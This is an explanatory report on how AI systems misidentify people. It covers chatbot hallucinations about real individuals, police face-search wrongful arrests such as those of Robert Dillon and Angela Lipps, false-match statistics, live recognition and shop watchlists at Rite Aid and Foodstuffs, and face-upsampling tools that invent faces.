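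noyb tried to keep Holmen's complaint in Norway by directing it at the American company and arguing that the Irish office makes no real decisions about the model. It did not work. By the end of June 2025 the Irish regulator had taken the lead, and in late November 2026, 20 months after filing, noyb still listed the case as pending. The birthday complaint went the same way. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that it reached the Irish regulator's complaint-handling unit in January 2025, and it was still pending that December.

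OpenAI sent Holmen a template answer when he first complained. After noyb made the case public, the company said it was still reviewing it and looking for new ways to reduce hallucinations, The Decoder reports.

### What could stop a repeat

Web search has probably helped Holmen most. noyb concedes that ChatGPT is less likely to repeat the story now that it can look things up. Search should also help with phone numbers, since most companies publish theirs, but only if the system chooses the right page. Seer Interactive found that 59% of the sources the models cited were third-party sites, where numbers can be out of date or planted by criminals. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that chatbots and AI search have sent people to fake call centres posing as airlines, travel platforms and banks. A sensible rule would be to give a company's number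 only if it appears on that company's own site. Search also makes it easier for a chatbot to find a private person's real address.

Unlearning is meant to remove memorised text from a trained model. Developers train the model further so that it no longer produces the unwanted facts, but this often seems to hide the facts more than delete them. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed. The models then recovered 88% of their accuracy from before unlearning on the other removed facts.

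Unlearning can't remove a story that was never in the training data, and it might make invention more likely if the model still recognizes the person's name after the facts are gone. Leaving all mention of a person out of future training avoids leaving a familiar name without facts, but it doesn't change the model already in use.

Filters work better for numbers than for names, because a phone number normally belongs to one person at a time. Google and OpenAI could block Fernando's nine digits, in any spacing, and almost nobody would lose a useful answer. Petrini says Fernando can use his rights under the GDPR to ask both companies to remove the number. He would have to ask every other chatbot developer separately, and a company that later took over the number would have to get the block lifted.

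## How police face searches lead to the arrest of the wrong person

Police who have a picture of an unknown suspect can run a one-to-many search, in which an algorithm compares that picture with every face in a database. Because two faces can only be more or less alike, the search returns a candidate list ranked by resemblance, and the suspect may not be on it. Police run these searches after a crime, unlike the live watchlist alerts covered in the next section.

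### From a security camera to a warrant

Robert Dillon's arrest in Florida is unusually well documented because he is suing the police. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on his behalf in July, describes the investigation almost day by day. It presents only his side, and the case is ongoing.

On 2 November 2023 a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. The next morning an officer used his phone to photograph the security footage on the restaurant's computer screen. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned to one side. The ACLU believes these phone pictures became the probe image, the image police search with.

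The search software finds the face in the probe image and converts it into a template, a set of numbers that describes the face. It then compares this template with the template of every face in the database and gives each pair a similarity score. FACES, a Florida system that the sheriff's office in Jacksonville can search, held over 38.5 million images in 2022, including mugshots and driving licence photos. The highest-scoring faces form the candidate list, which can contain hundreds of faces. An officer then decides which of these people, if any, to investigate.

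A sergeant at the sheriff's office ran the search for the Jacksonville Beach police. According to the investigating officer's notes, the sergeant reported that Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away, was "a 93% match on facial features". The ACLU alleges that the sergeant did not mention how many other candidates there were or how they had scored.

In January 2024 police showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure. A judge signed an arrest warrant on 1 August. A deputy arrested Dillon at home that month, and Dillon spent a night in jail.

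By then the investigator had evidence in Dillon's favour. Number-plate camera records he had requested showed neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident or the days before and after. Dillon had told him by phone that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. The manager knew the culprit as a regular customer, which made her a better witness but also made a man from 300 miles away a very unlikely suspect. The ACLU says that the warrant application left all of this out, and that police never showed the girl a photograph and apparently never asked McDonald's for records of the culprit's order.

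Prosecutors cleared Dillon after he sent them text messages indicating he had worked a normal day, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*.

### Why someone always comes first

Without a threshold, the algorithm sorts the whole database by similarity, so some face always ranks first. If the database has no picture of the culprit, the top face belongs to an innocent person who looks like him. The officer cannot tell from the list alone whether the culprit is in the database.

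A similarity score measures how close two face templates are, on a scale that the developer chooses, so one algorithm may use scores such as 0.8 and another scores such as 3,500. Turning a score into a probability requires knowing how often two different people score that highly and how likely it was that the culprit was in the database. A judge who reads "93% match" in a warrant application could easily, but wrongly, conclude that the chance of a mistake is only 7%.

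A threshold lets the system return nobody when no face is similar enough. But a large database gives chance many opportunities. Let f be the probability that images of two different people score above the threshold in a single comparison, and let N be the number of images in the database, none of them showing the culprit. Then:

probability of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − f)^N

The expected number of false matches is f × N. An f of one in a million sounds negligible, but it isn't when the database is large:

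| Images in database | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

To bring the chance down to 1% with ten million images, f would have to be about one in a billion.

The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent, so that one false match doesn't make another more likely. But they all share the same probe image. If that image is blurred or shows a very ordinary face, it will score highly against many people. Relatives also violate the assumption, as do people with several mugshots in the database. False matches therefore come in clusters, with dozens in some searches and none in others. The average number per search is still f × N, but the chance of at least one false match can be lower than the formula suggests.

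### The test of the British police algorithm

British police search the Police National Database with an algorithm from the company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested it for the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, using photos of 401 volunteers and about 180,000 police custody images. In 3,513 searches, the database held another photo of the volunteer, and the algorithm ranked it first in 3,510 of them. In another 3,914 searches, the database held no photo of the volunteer, so any match it returned was false.

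The false positive rate here is the share of those 3,914 searches that returned at least one face above the threshold. The searches are grouped by the ethnicity of the person in the probe image.

| Threshold | Right person found, if present | False positive rate, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
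| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The false positive rate varied by sex and age as well as ethnicity. At a threshold of 0.80, it was 0.4% for Black men, about a twenty-fifth of the rate for Black women. It was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41. The strictest setting eliminated false positives, but the share of volunteers the system found still differed by ethnicity, at 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of white volunteers and only 87% of Black volunteers.

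A false match harms someone in the database, usually of the same ethnicity and sex as the person in the probe image. The laboratory estimated who would be falsely matched, at a threshold of 0.70, if the suspects police searched for had the same mix of ethnicity and sex as the people actually arrested. Asian men made up about 7% of the arrests but 27% of the top-ranked false candidates. For Black women the figures were 1% and 9%, and for white men 69% and 29%. The test database held equal numbers from each group. The real database does not, so the true shares will differ.

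The base rate matters here too. In these searches, it is the share of culprits who are in the database. Suppose police run 100 searches at a threshold of 0.80. If half the culprits are in the database, police should get about 50 correct matches and one or two false ones, so 97% of the matches are right. If only one culprit in 20 is in it, they should get about five correct matches and two or three false ones, so 66% are right.

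The real database is also over 100 times as large as the one in the test. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that it holds more than 19 million custody photos. Scaling up the overall 2.7% with the formula gives a 94% chance of at least one false match when the culprit is not in the database. Doing the same for each group separately gives about 4% for white suspects and over 99% for Black suspects. These numbers are very rough because the national database has a different mix of people, but they show how misleading a single average can be when false matches cluster.

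Police have an incentive to accept more false matches, because a stricter face search system also gives them fewer leads. Wilding and Boffey report that British forces successfully lobbied to use a biased version of the system, complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

### Where the differences come from

An algorithm learns to tell people apart by training on a large collection of labelled photos. If the collection contains few Black women, the algorithm learns less about what distinguishes one from another and gives different women similar templates. Photos of two different Black women then receive similarity scores that are too high.

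In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition algorithms from around the world, found that many American algorithms produced more false positives for East Asian faces than for white ones, while a number of Chinese algorithms did not. The most likely reason is that Chinese developers trained on more East Asian faces, though NIST did not have the training data to prove it.

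Poor images add to the problem. A blurred or dark picture loses the fine detail that distinguishes people, leaving broad features that many people share. Cameras can also lose more detail on dark skin in bad light, but this probably explains little of the British result, because the volunteers' photos were generally sharp and well posed.

The gap between groups can be avoided. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested the planned replacement for Cognitec's algorithm in the same way. Across a wide range of thresholds, the replacement found every volunteer who was in the database and returned nobody for volunteers who were not. The laboratory then lowered the threshold until 5% of searches for people not in the database gave a false positive. Even then, the only statistically significant difference in false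 positives was between age groups.

NIST's newest results seem similar. Biometric Update reports that most algorithms have shown bias in NIST's tests, but that the top-ranked ones now show very small differences between groups. The Home Office planned to start testing the new British algorithm in police work in early 2026.

An algorithm that scores perfectly on good photos can still fail on bad ones. The FACES system used by the Jacksonville sheriff's office also runs Idemia algorithms, according to Biometric Update. They may be a different version from the one tested in Britain, but no version can recover detail that a phone picture of a computer screen didn't capture. Dillon is white, so eliminating ethnic bias would not necessarily have helped him.

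### A line-up that repeats the search

The manager's choice of Dillon depended on the algorithm's match, though it looked like separate evidence. Police normally surround a suspect's photo with "fillers", pictures of people known to be innocent who resemble the suspect. The algorithm had picked Dillon out of a huge database because he resembled the culprit. The fillers resembled Dillon, so they probably looked less like the culprit than he did. A witness who compares the six pictures with her memory will tend to choose the algorithm's candidate, whether or not he is guilty.

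Some invented figures show how much a look-alike weakens line-up evidence. Say a witness picks the real culprit 80% of the time when he is in the line-up, and picks an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time. Her choice then makes the odds of guilt eight times higher. If she would pick an innocent look-alike 60% of the time, her choice raises the odds by only a third. Her confidence doesn't help, since an honest witness can be very sure when she picks a close look-alike.

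Police could fill the other places in the lineup with faces from the same candidate list, which would look more like the suspect. But they don't know that those people are innocent, so a wrong pick could create another false suspect. It is safer to look first for evidence that has nothing to do with the person's face.

Robert Williams was an early victim of such a line-up. Detroit police arrested him in January 2020 over a theft of watches and held him for about 30 hours. The witness who picked his photo, a security contractor, had seen the theft only on video. Williams had been driving home from work at the time of the theft and had posted a video from the car, so police could have cleared him before the arrest by asking where he had been.

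The ACLU complaint says that in more than half of 15 known American cases, a witness picked the wrong person from a set of photos that included the false match.

### The jailing of Angela Lipps

In the spring of 2025, a woman used a fake identity card in a series of bank frauds around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran a search with Clearview AI, whose database contains more than 60 billion images from websites and social media, PPC Land reports. The search returned a social media photo of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee.

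According to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), Lipps's lawsuit says that the probe image was the picture on the fake card. If the fraudster had put someone else's photo on the card, the search could have identified that photo correctly and still led police to an innocent woman. Police could have guarded against this possibility by comparing Lipps with the security footage. Her lawsuit says she differed from the woman on film in build, facial features and tattoos.

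Bank records eventually showed that Lipps had been in Tennessee during the crimes. Nathan Freed Wessler, an ACLU lawyer, told A&E that police also had the culprit's fingerprints and DNA. If so, they could have tested the match before anyone arrested her.

News reports disagree about how long Lipps spent in jail. PPC Land gives five months, Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026) nearly six, and ABC News six. The most precise source is a police timeline in *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (Coen, 2026). It shows that police arrested her on 14 July 2025, and that she reached the jail in North Dakota on 30 October and left it on 23 December. That makes 108 days in Tennessee and 54 in North Dakota, a total of 162 days, or a little over five months. Her lawsuit gives the release date as Christmas Eve, which would add one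 day.

The false match may not account for all of that time. ABC News, citing the lawsuit, reports that Tennessee held Lipps while it dealt with alleged probation violations from an earlier, unrelated case. The available accounts don't show whether those violations would have led to jail without the arrest.

The mistake was corrected quickly once someone looked into it. Her lawyer told prosecutors on 12 December that he had evidence in her favour, and she was released 11 days later. Fargo police say they did not know she was in custody until 5 December.

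Fargo's former police chief, Dave Zibolski, defended the process in March 2026, pointing out that a prosecutor and a judge had reviewed the case before the warrant. But he admitted "investigative errors" and said police should not have used the face recognition tool, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026). The city denies all of Lipps's allegations and has asked the court to dismiss her $10 million claim.

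### An arrest in Southampton

Alvi Choudhury's photo was in the British database only because police had wrongly arrested him once before. A search then linked that photo to security footage of a burglar in Milton Keynes, more than 100 miles from Choudhury's home in Southampton. Police held him for almost ten hours.

Gould, Choudhury's solicitor, lists the warning signs in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*. Choudhury had no convictions, and his photo was over four years older than the crime. Gould thinks the officers who reviewed the match noticed that both men looked Asian and missed the clear differences between them. The officers who came to interview Choudhury soon agreed that he was not the man in the picture. A careful look at his face before the arrest might have prevented it, although experiments in a later section show that people are often poor at comparing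 strangers' faces.

Gould cites the National Physical Laboratory's false positive rates of 5.3% for Asian men and 5.2% for people in their twenties, both at a threshold of 0.80. These rates make it plausible that Choudhury faced a higher risk of a false match than an older white man. They are not enough to establish whether bias caused this particular match without the threshold used and the other candidates' scores.

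### Nine, fourteen, fifteen or more

Counts of wrongful arrests after face searches in the United States vary. Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification* calls Lipps at least the ninth American affected. Yu and Wessler, both of the ACLU, count Kimberlee Williams, the Oklahoma woman arrested over the Maryland case in the first section, as the fourteenth. Biometric Update counts Dillon as the fifteenth.

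Part of the difference comes from how long arrests take to become public. Kimberlee Williams's 2021 arrest became public only in April 2026, and Christopher Gatlin's in St. Louis took more than three years. A list from early 2026 would therefore be shorter than one from that summer, even if no arrests had happened in between.

The lists also seem to include different people. The ACLU's July complaint still gives a total of 15, although it includes Jalil Richardson, a North Carolina man whose case became public only in June. He spent nearly three months in jail over a car theft in Jacksonville. The complaint also describes Willie Lynch, whom Jacksonville police arrested over a drug sale in 2015, but it isn't clear whether he is one of the 15. Lynch maintained that the search had produced the wrong man. The complaint does not name Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested in 2024 over a cheque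 fraud in Kentucky.

All these counts are minimums, partly because someone who pleads guilty to a lesser charge to get out of jail is unlikely to appear on any list.

### From a lead to proof

Police value these searches because they can produce a suspect when nothing else does. The investigator in Dillon's case had already checked booking photos and the local sex offender register without success. The British test shows that even the older algorithm nearly always ranks the culprit first when he is in the database and the photo is good. A search can also help an innocent suspect by turning up someone who fits the evidence better. These are good reasons to use the searches to find leads, but a search result alone is not enough to justify an arrest.

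Most police policies already state that a face search result is only a lead. The Jacksonville Beach force describes results as "strictly investigative leads", and British guidance uses almost the same words. But such policies often don't specify what an officer has to do next. According to the ACLU complaint, the Jacksonville Beach policy did not state what other evidence an officer needed before holding a line-up or asking for a warrant.

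Detroit has a more specific rule, which it adopted in 2024 when it settled Robert Williams's lawsuit. Its police may not arrest anyone based only on a face search result and a photo line-up that followed it, because the line-up is not independent of the search. The rule would have blocked Dillon's arrest unless police found other evidence against him. Indiana has a similar ban, and at least 20 American jurisdictions, including San Francisco and Boston, ban police from using face recognition altogether.

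Courts may add a stronger incentive. On 6 November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky, Chad Meredith, allowed Osorio to sue Ryan Kilmer, the detective behind his arrest. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that Meredith ruled the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused at this stage to grant Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects American officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law. Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

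In Osorio's case, the match clearly needed checking. The search had linked the suspect to two different men, Osorio in Nebraska and the owner of a Facebook profile, according to *Federal judge rules detective can be sued for jailing man* (Uniting Now, 2026), so at least one match had to be wrong. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank.

Meredith found "good reason" to think that Kilmer would not have got his warrant if he had fully explained how he settled on Osorio. That finding counters Zibolski's argument that a prosecutor and a judge had reviewed the evidence against Lipps, because reviewers can only weigh what an officer gives them. The ruling does not bind judges elsewhere, and Osorio still has to prove his case.

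## How live face recognition and shop watchlists flag the wrong person

In live face recognition, a camera in a street or shop doorway captures everyone who passes, and the system compares each face with a watchlist of people the police or the shop want to find. Almost nobody who passes is on the list. By contrast, a detective who searches stored photographs compares one unknown face with millions of known ones, far more than a watchlist contains.

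Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* describes a five-month trial that ended on 31 October 2026. The software compared each passing face with the watchlist and raised an alert if the similarity score passed a set threshold. Otherwise it pixelated the face and kept no data. An officer looked at each alert and decided whether to approach the person.

The system usually returns no match, so it doesn't put an innocent look-alike first by default, as the searches in the previous section do. But an officer has only seconds to compare two faces before someone walks out of sight, whereas the detective who pursued Robert Dillon had nine months. People stopped in the street can often prove who they are on the spot, so most mistakes last only a few minutes. A shop guard, though, may simply tell a customer to leave.

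Live face recognition needs an extremely accurate algorithm to work at all, because it compares each passing face with every face on a watchlist. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists every use of the technology by London's main police force from 6 January to 16 October, always with a threshold of 0.64. The entries add up to about 4.65 million faces, checked against watchlists of about 15,000 to 19,000. That makes over 80 billion comparisons, which produced 17 confirmed false alerts, or about one for every five billion.

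### Errors per face and errors per alert

The Western Australian cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces and raised 292 alerts, nine of them wrong. Police give the error rate as 0.00065%, which is the number of wrong alerts divided by the number of faces scanned. The share of alerts that were wrong is 3.1%, or about one in 32. The campaign group Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police figure was calculated, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026).

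Both calculations are correct. The first is in effect the false positive rate, and the second is 100% minus the precision. Police quote the first because it shows how few passers-by the system wrongly flags. Critics prefer the second because the first includes more than a million people who were never on the list, and dividing by a large enough crowd makes almost any number of errors look negligible.

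In a trial at London railway stations, British Transport Police had scanned over 330,000 faces by June 2026 and received only one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | False share of alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
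| Western Australia, June–October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
| London streets, January–October 2026 | About 4.65 million | About 2,880 | 17 | 0.0004% | 0.6% |
| London stations, to June 2026 | Over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |

The station trial has the lowest error rate per face, although its only alert was wrong. One alert is too few to estimate how often its alerts are wrong, but a system that could not recognise anyone would have had an equally low error rate per face. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that the trial went on to scan more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000, still with one false match and no arrests directly from face recognition.

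Alerts in Western Australia were wrong about five times as often as those on London's streets. This is probably less because of the software than because fewer people on the watchlist walked past the cameras. Western Australia Police Force planned to use the same algorithm as the Metropolitan Police, made by the Japanese company NEC, according to its *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025). But London had about six correct alerts for every 10,000 faces, and Western Australia had only two. Western Australia's watchlist was also smaller, with about 4,000 people according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia’s LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation* and 8,000 according to AAP's *AI-assisted face scanning tech nabbing wanted people*. When fewer listed people walk past, a larger share of alerts are false, which is the base-rate effect from the first section.

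The London figure of 0.6% may be slightly too low. The force's record classes about 50 more alerts as true but "unconfirmed", presumably because officers never established who the person was. If all of these were wrong, the false share would be 2.3%. The record also contains mistakes. It gives a rate of 0.00008% for a deployment in Uxbridge with one false alert among 12,308 faces, which is a hundred times too low.

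These systems have improved greatly. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology and False Arrest* (2026) cites older University of Essex research in which 14 of 22 matches that led to a police stop were wrong.

### Who gets stopped

The Metropolitan Police's live face recognition scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025 and produced ten false alerts, a rate of 0.0003% per face, according to the force's annual report. *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Metropolitan Police, 2025) reports that the deployments led to 962 arrests. If each arrest came from a separate correct alert, at most about 1% of alerts were false. Officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested none of them.

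Police in Western Australia didn't arrest anyone over a false alert either, but CaraComp reports that officers spoke to all nine people who were falsely flagged. Human review therefore prevented arrests but none of the mistaken approaches. This is to be expected, because the people who trigger false alerts are the ones who look most like somebody on the list. The force's privacy assessment lists "unlawful engagement due to false alerts" as a possible consequence of the trial.

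Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in London were Black, according to BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The force said the sample was very small and any demographic imbalance was not statistically significant. That depends on who walked past the cameras. If false alerts were random and 40% of passers-by were Black, eight or more of the ten people flagged would be Black about 1% of the time. If half of passers-by were Black, it would happen about 5% of the time. The make-up of the watchlist matters too, because a false alert happens when a passer-by looks like someone on the list. Even a fair algorithm could flag one group more often if that group made up much of the list.

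Even a short stop can be unpleasant. Shaun Thompson, whom a London camera misidentified in February 2024, told the BBC that the experience was "intimidating" and "aggressive". He and the campaign group Big Brother Watch challenged the Metropolitan Police's use of live face recognition in court. The force won, and its *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* quotes the commissioner calling the judgment an important victory for public safety.

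Big Brother Watch also objects that most people flagged in London were not wanted for arrest. This is a different complaint, because an alert counts as correct if it identifies the right person, whatever the reason for listing them. In a Western Australian trial, officers engaged with 146 registered sex offenders after correct alerts, and the trial led to 122 arrests. Officers may have good reason to check whether an offender is obeying a court order, but a correct alert is not evidence of a new crime.

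### Rite Aid's watchlist

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of American stores from 2012 to 2020 without telling its customers. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection regulator, sued the company over it. Rite Aid settled, so the allegations never went to trial.

The FTC alleges that Rite Aid directed its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". Employees uploaded stills from security cameras and pictures from their own phones, often dark or blurred, and the watchlist grew to tens of thousands of people. When a customer seemed to match someone on it, staff received an alert on a company phone. Most entries carried the instruction "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused.

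One of Rite Aid's suppliers had stated in writing that it made no promises about the accuracy of its product, but Rite Aid didn't ask whether anyone had tested the system. Rite Aid already knew about the false matches when it moved to a second supplier, and it again didn't ask for test results. Its training materials barely covered false positives, if at all, and it kept no proper record of whether alerts were correct.

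In one five-day period, a single image set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores between New York and Seattle. Another image, which staff in the Bronx had uploaded in May 2020, set off over 1,000 alerts in the following months, nearly 5% of all the system's alerts in that period. About 99% of the alerts for that image came from the Los Angeles area. Four alerts placed the person in both New York and California within 24 hours.

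A poor watchlist image does more damage than a poor probe image in a police search. A detective uses the probe for one investigation, while the watchlist image can lead to false accusations against new customers every day until someone removes it. Sharing the image across the country increases the number of people it can wrongly match. Rite Aid could have found its worst images by looking for entries that triggered alerts in distant cities on the same day, without knowing how the algorithm worked.

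The FTC counts thousands of false matches and says they were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas. Employees followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave and accused them of theft in front of their families. Some customers had to leave without their prescriptions. According to CBS News, a worker searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match, and her mother missed work because the child was so upset.

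According to VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years*, Rite Aid described the system as a pilot in "a limited number of stores" that it had ended more than three years earlier, before the investigation began. The settlement banned the company for five years from using face recognition for security. It also required Rite Aid to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell people in future if it put them on a watchlist.

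### When the match is right and the accusation is wrong

Most of the customers in the FTC's case had been matched to the wrong person. A shop can also accuse an innocent person whom the software has recognised correctly. Suppose a customer pays for a bottle of perfume, but a guard who missed the payment thinks she stole it and adds her face to the watchlist. On her next visit, the system correctly matches her face to that entry, and staff throw her out because of the guard's mistake.

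A more accurate algorithm prevents bad matches but makes a wrong watchlist entry more harmful, because it recognises the listed person more often. If a watchlist includes ten innocent customers who each visit the shop once a month, an algorithm that recognises listed people 80% of the time will flag these customers about eight times a month in total. A perfect algorithm will flag them ten times.

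The usual error figures don't measure this. All ten alerts would count as correct, so the shop could report no false alerts while ejecting ten innocent people a month. To learn how often its accusations are wrong, the shop would have to check a sample of watchlist entries against the original evidence.

Staff can also approach the wrong customer after a correct alert, such as someone in a similar coat standing near the person on the list. Better matching can't prevent that either. A guard can reduce the risk by comparing the customer's face with both pictures again before speaking to them.

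Preventing wrong watchlist entries requires evidence of the offence and a second person to check it. Each entry also needs an expiry date so that a mistake doesn't last for years. Notifying people when they are added helps too, because otherwise an innocent shopper finds out only when staff eject her, and the footage that would clear her may be gone by then.

### The New Zealand supermarket trial

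Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket group, tested face recognition in 25 stores from 8 February to 7 September 2024, while the Office of the Privacy Commissioner ran an inquiry into the trial. The cameras made 225,972,004 scans, often several of the same person. The system raised 1,742 alerts, of which staff confirmed 1,208. These figures come from the inquiry's report, *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology*.

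That leaves 534 alerts without a confirmed match, or 31%. Some of them may have been correct, and staff did not necessarily approach the customers flagged. Even if all 534 were wrong, the error rate per scan would be 0.00024%, less than half of Western Australia's. But the share of alerts that were false could be ten times as high as in Western Australia, because people on the watchlist were rarer among those scanned. The supermarkets had about five confirmed matches per million scans, while the Australian police had about 200 correct alerts per million faces.

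The number of customers whom staff wrongly confronted is uncertain. *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, by Mary Sagen, a critic of the trial, reviews the inquiry report. The report estimates that in up to 13 cases staff approached someone without the required check by two people, or found out afterwards that they had the wrong person. In another 104 cases the stores' notes were unclear or incomplete. Sagen adds these up to 117 potential failures. That total, about 7% of alerts, is a reasonable upper limit, but unclear or incomplete notes don't mean that staff accused an innocent person.

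According to Sagen, the inquiry found that Foodstuffs should have checked for low-quality watchlist images before the trial started, and that its failure to do so was one of four factors behind a serious misidentification. The company told RNZ (2024), New Zealand's public broadcaster, that it had apologised to misidentified customers, given staff more training and changed its checks.

In June 2025, the regulator reported that the trial was lawful. It called the intrusion on privacy high, because the cameras capture every customer's face, but judged that safeguards had reduced it to an acceptable level. It also asked for improvements before any permanent use.

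Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) sets out the current rules. Two trained employees must confirm both that a person belongs on the watchlist and that an alert shows the right person. Staff may not enrol anyone under 18. Each store keeps its own list, so one bad image can't lead to false accusations across the country, as it did at Rite Aid. The company has also raised the threshold from 90% to 93%, slightly above the 92.5% that the regulator recommended. It calls this an "accuracy level", but the number is a similarity score, like the "93% match" in Dillon's case, and doesn't mean that 93% of alerts are right.

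These rules address both bad matches and wrong watchlist entries, though unequally. The higher threshold can prevent only bad matches. Preventing wrong entries depends on the two employees, who must reasonably believe, based on evidence, that someone committed an offence or helped with one. Neither a court nor the police has to agree with them.

The analytics firm Scarlatti estimated that the trial also reduced serious harmful behaviour, such as assaults, by 16%, according to Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use*. That came to about 115 incidents, or fewer than five per store. By July 2026, Scarlatti estimated a 13% reduction since the trial began, with 369 serious incidents avoided, 23% less shoplifting and 31% fewer breaches of trespass notices.

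The regulator accepted that the technology had reduced serious harm. That is plausible, since staff can't easily keep out someone they don't recognise, but the size of the effect is less certain than the percentages suggest. Foodstuffs paid for the evaluation, and the stores weren't randomly assigned. Sagen writes that the original comparison with other supermarkets failed because those stores stopped reporting regularly. The evaluation then relied on changes over time, which makes it harder to separate the effect of the cameras from anything else that changed in the same months.

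Guards who work from memory also approach the wrong people, so the cameras are responsible only for the wrongful approaches that would not have happened without them. In the inquiry report, which Sagen quotes, Scarlatti's best judgement was that the technology most likely makes false approaches more common, because staff approached more people overall. Biometric Update's *New Zealand’s privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial* adds that questions remain about bias against Māori and Pacific people. The trial can't answer them because, as Sagen points out, the stores' records are too poor to count misidentifications by ethnicity.

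## How chatbots and image tools misname people in photographs

Face recognition starts from a face that a camera recorded. People who investigate crimes online now also use chatbots and image generators, which can sharpen a blurred face or fill in a covered one, but the resulting face may not belong to any real person. These tools can also answer questions about who is in a photo, and the name they give may come from a rumour.

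### Many faces fit the same pixels

When software shrinks a portrait from 1,024 × 1,024 pixels to 16 × 16, each new pixel is roughly the average of 4,096 old ones. Many different sets of 4,096 values have the same average, so many different faces shrink to the same tiny image, and no one can tell from that image alone which face was the original.

Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020) built *PULSE*, an upsampling program, which makes small pictures larger and sharper. It uses a generator, a model that turns random numbers into realistic faces. PULSE starts with a random face, shrinks it, measures how far the result differs from the blurred input, and adjusts the generator's numbers to reduce the difference. After 100 steps, it should have a sharp face that shrinks to almost exactly the blurred one. When the researchers started from different random faces, they got visibly different people who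 all fitted the same input.

Earlier programs minimised the average error per pixel, which is best done by averaging all the faces that fit the input. The resulting blur at least let viewers see how much was unknown, whereas PULSE produces one sharp face. Forty people rated its pictures 3.60 out of 5 on average, close to the 3.74 they gave real photos. But they were rating how good the pictures looked, so a picture of the wrong person could still score highly.

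Which face the model draws depends on what it learned in training:

probability of a face, given the blurred image ∝ how common such faces are in the model × how well the face fits the blurred image

The faces that fit a blurred photo all match it about equally well, so the program's choice between them depends on how likely its generator is to produce each one. Menon and colleagues found that their generator produced white faces much more often than others, and cite an analysis in which 72.6% of its faces were white. The program could therefore turn a blurred photo of a Black man into a sharp picture of a white one.

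A mask is worse than a blur because the covered pixels contain no information about the mouth or chin. Image tools have improved greatly since 2020, but they can't recover information that a picture lacks. *HDRFace* (2026), a paper on a recent restoration model, says that the true face stays ambiguous once the input has lost the details that identify a person. In *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification*, Cooper and Farid (2026) tested whether faces unmasked by commercial tools could be matched to the right people, and concluded that the tools are not suitable for identification.

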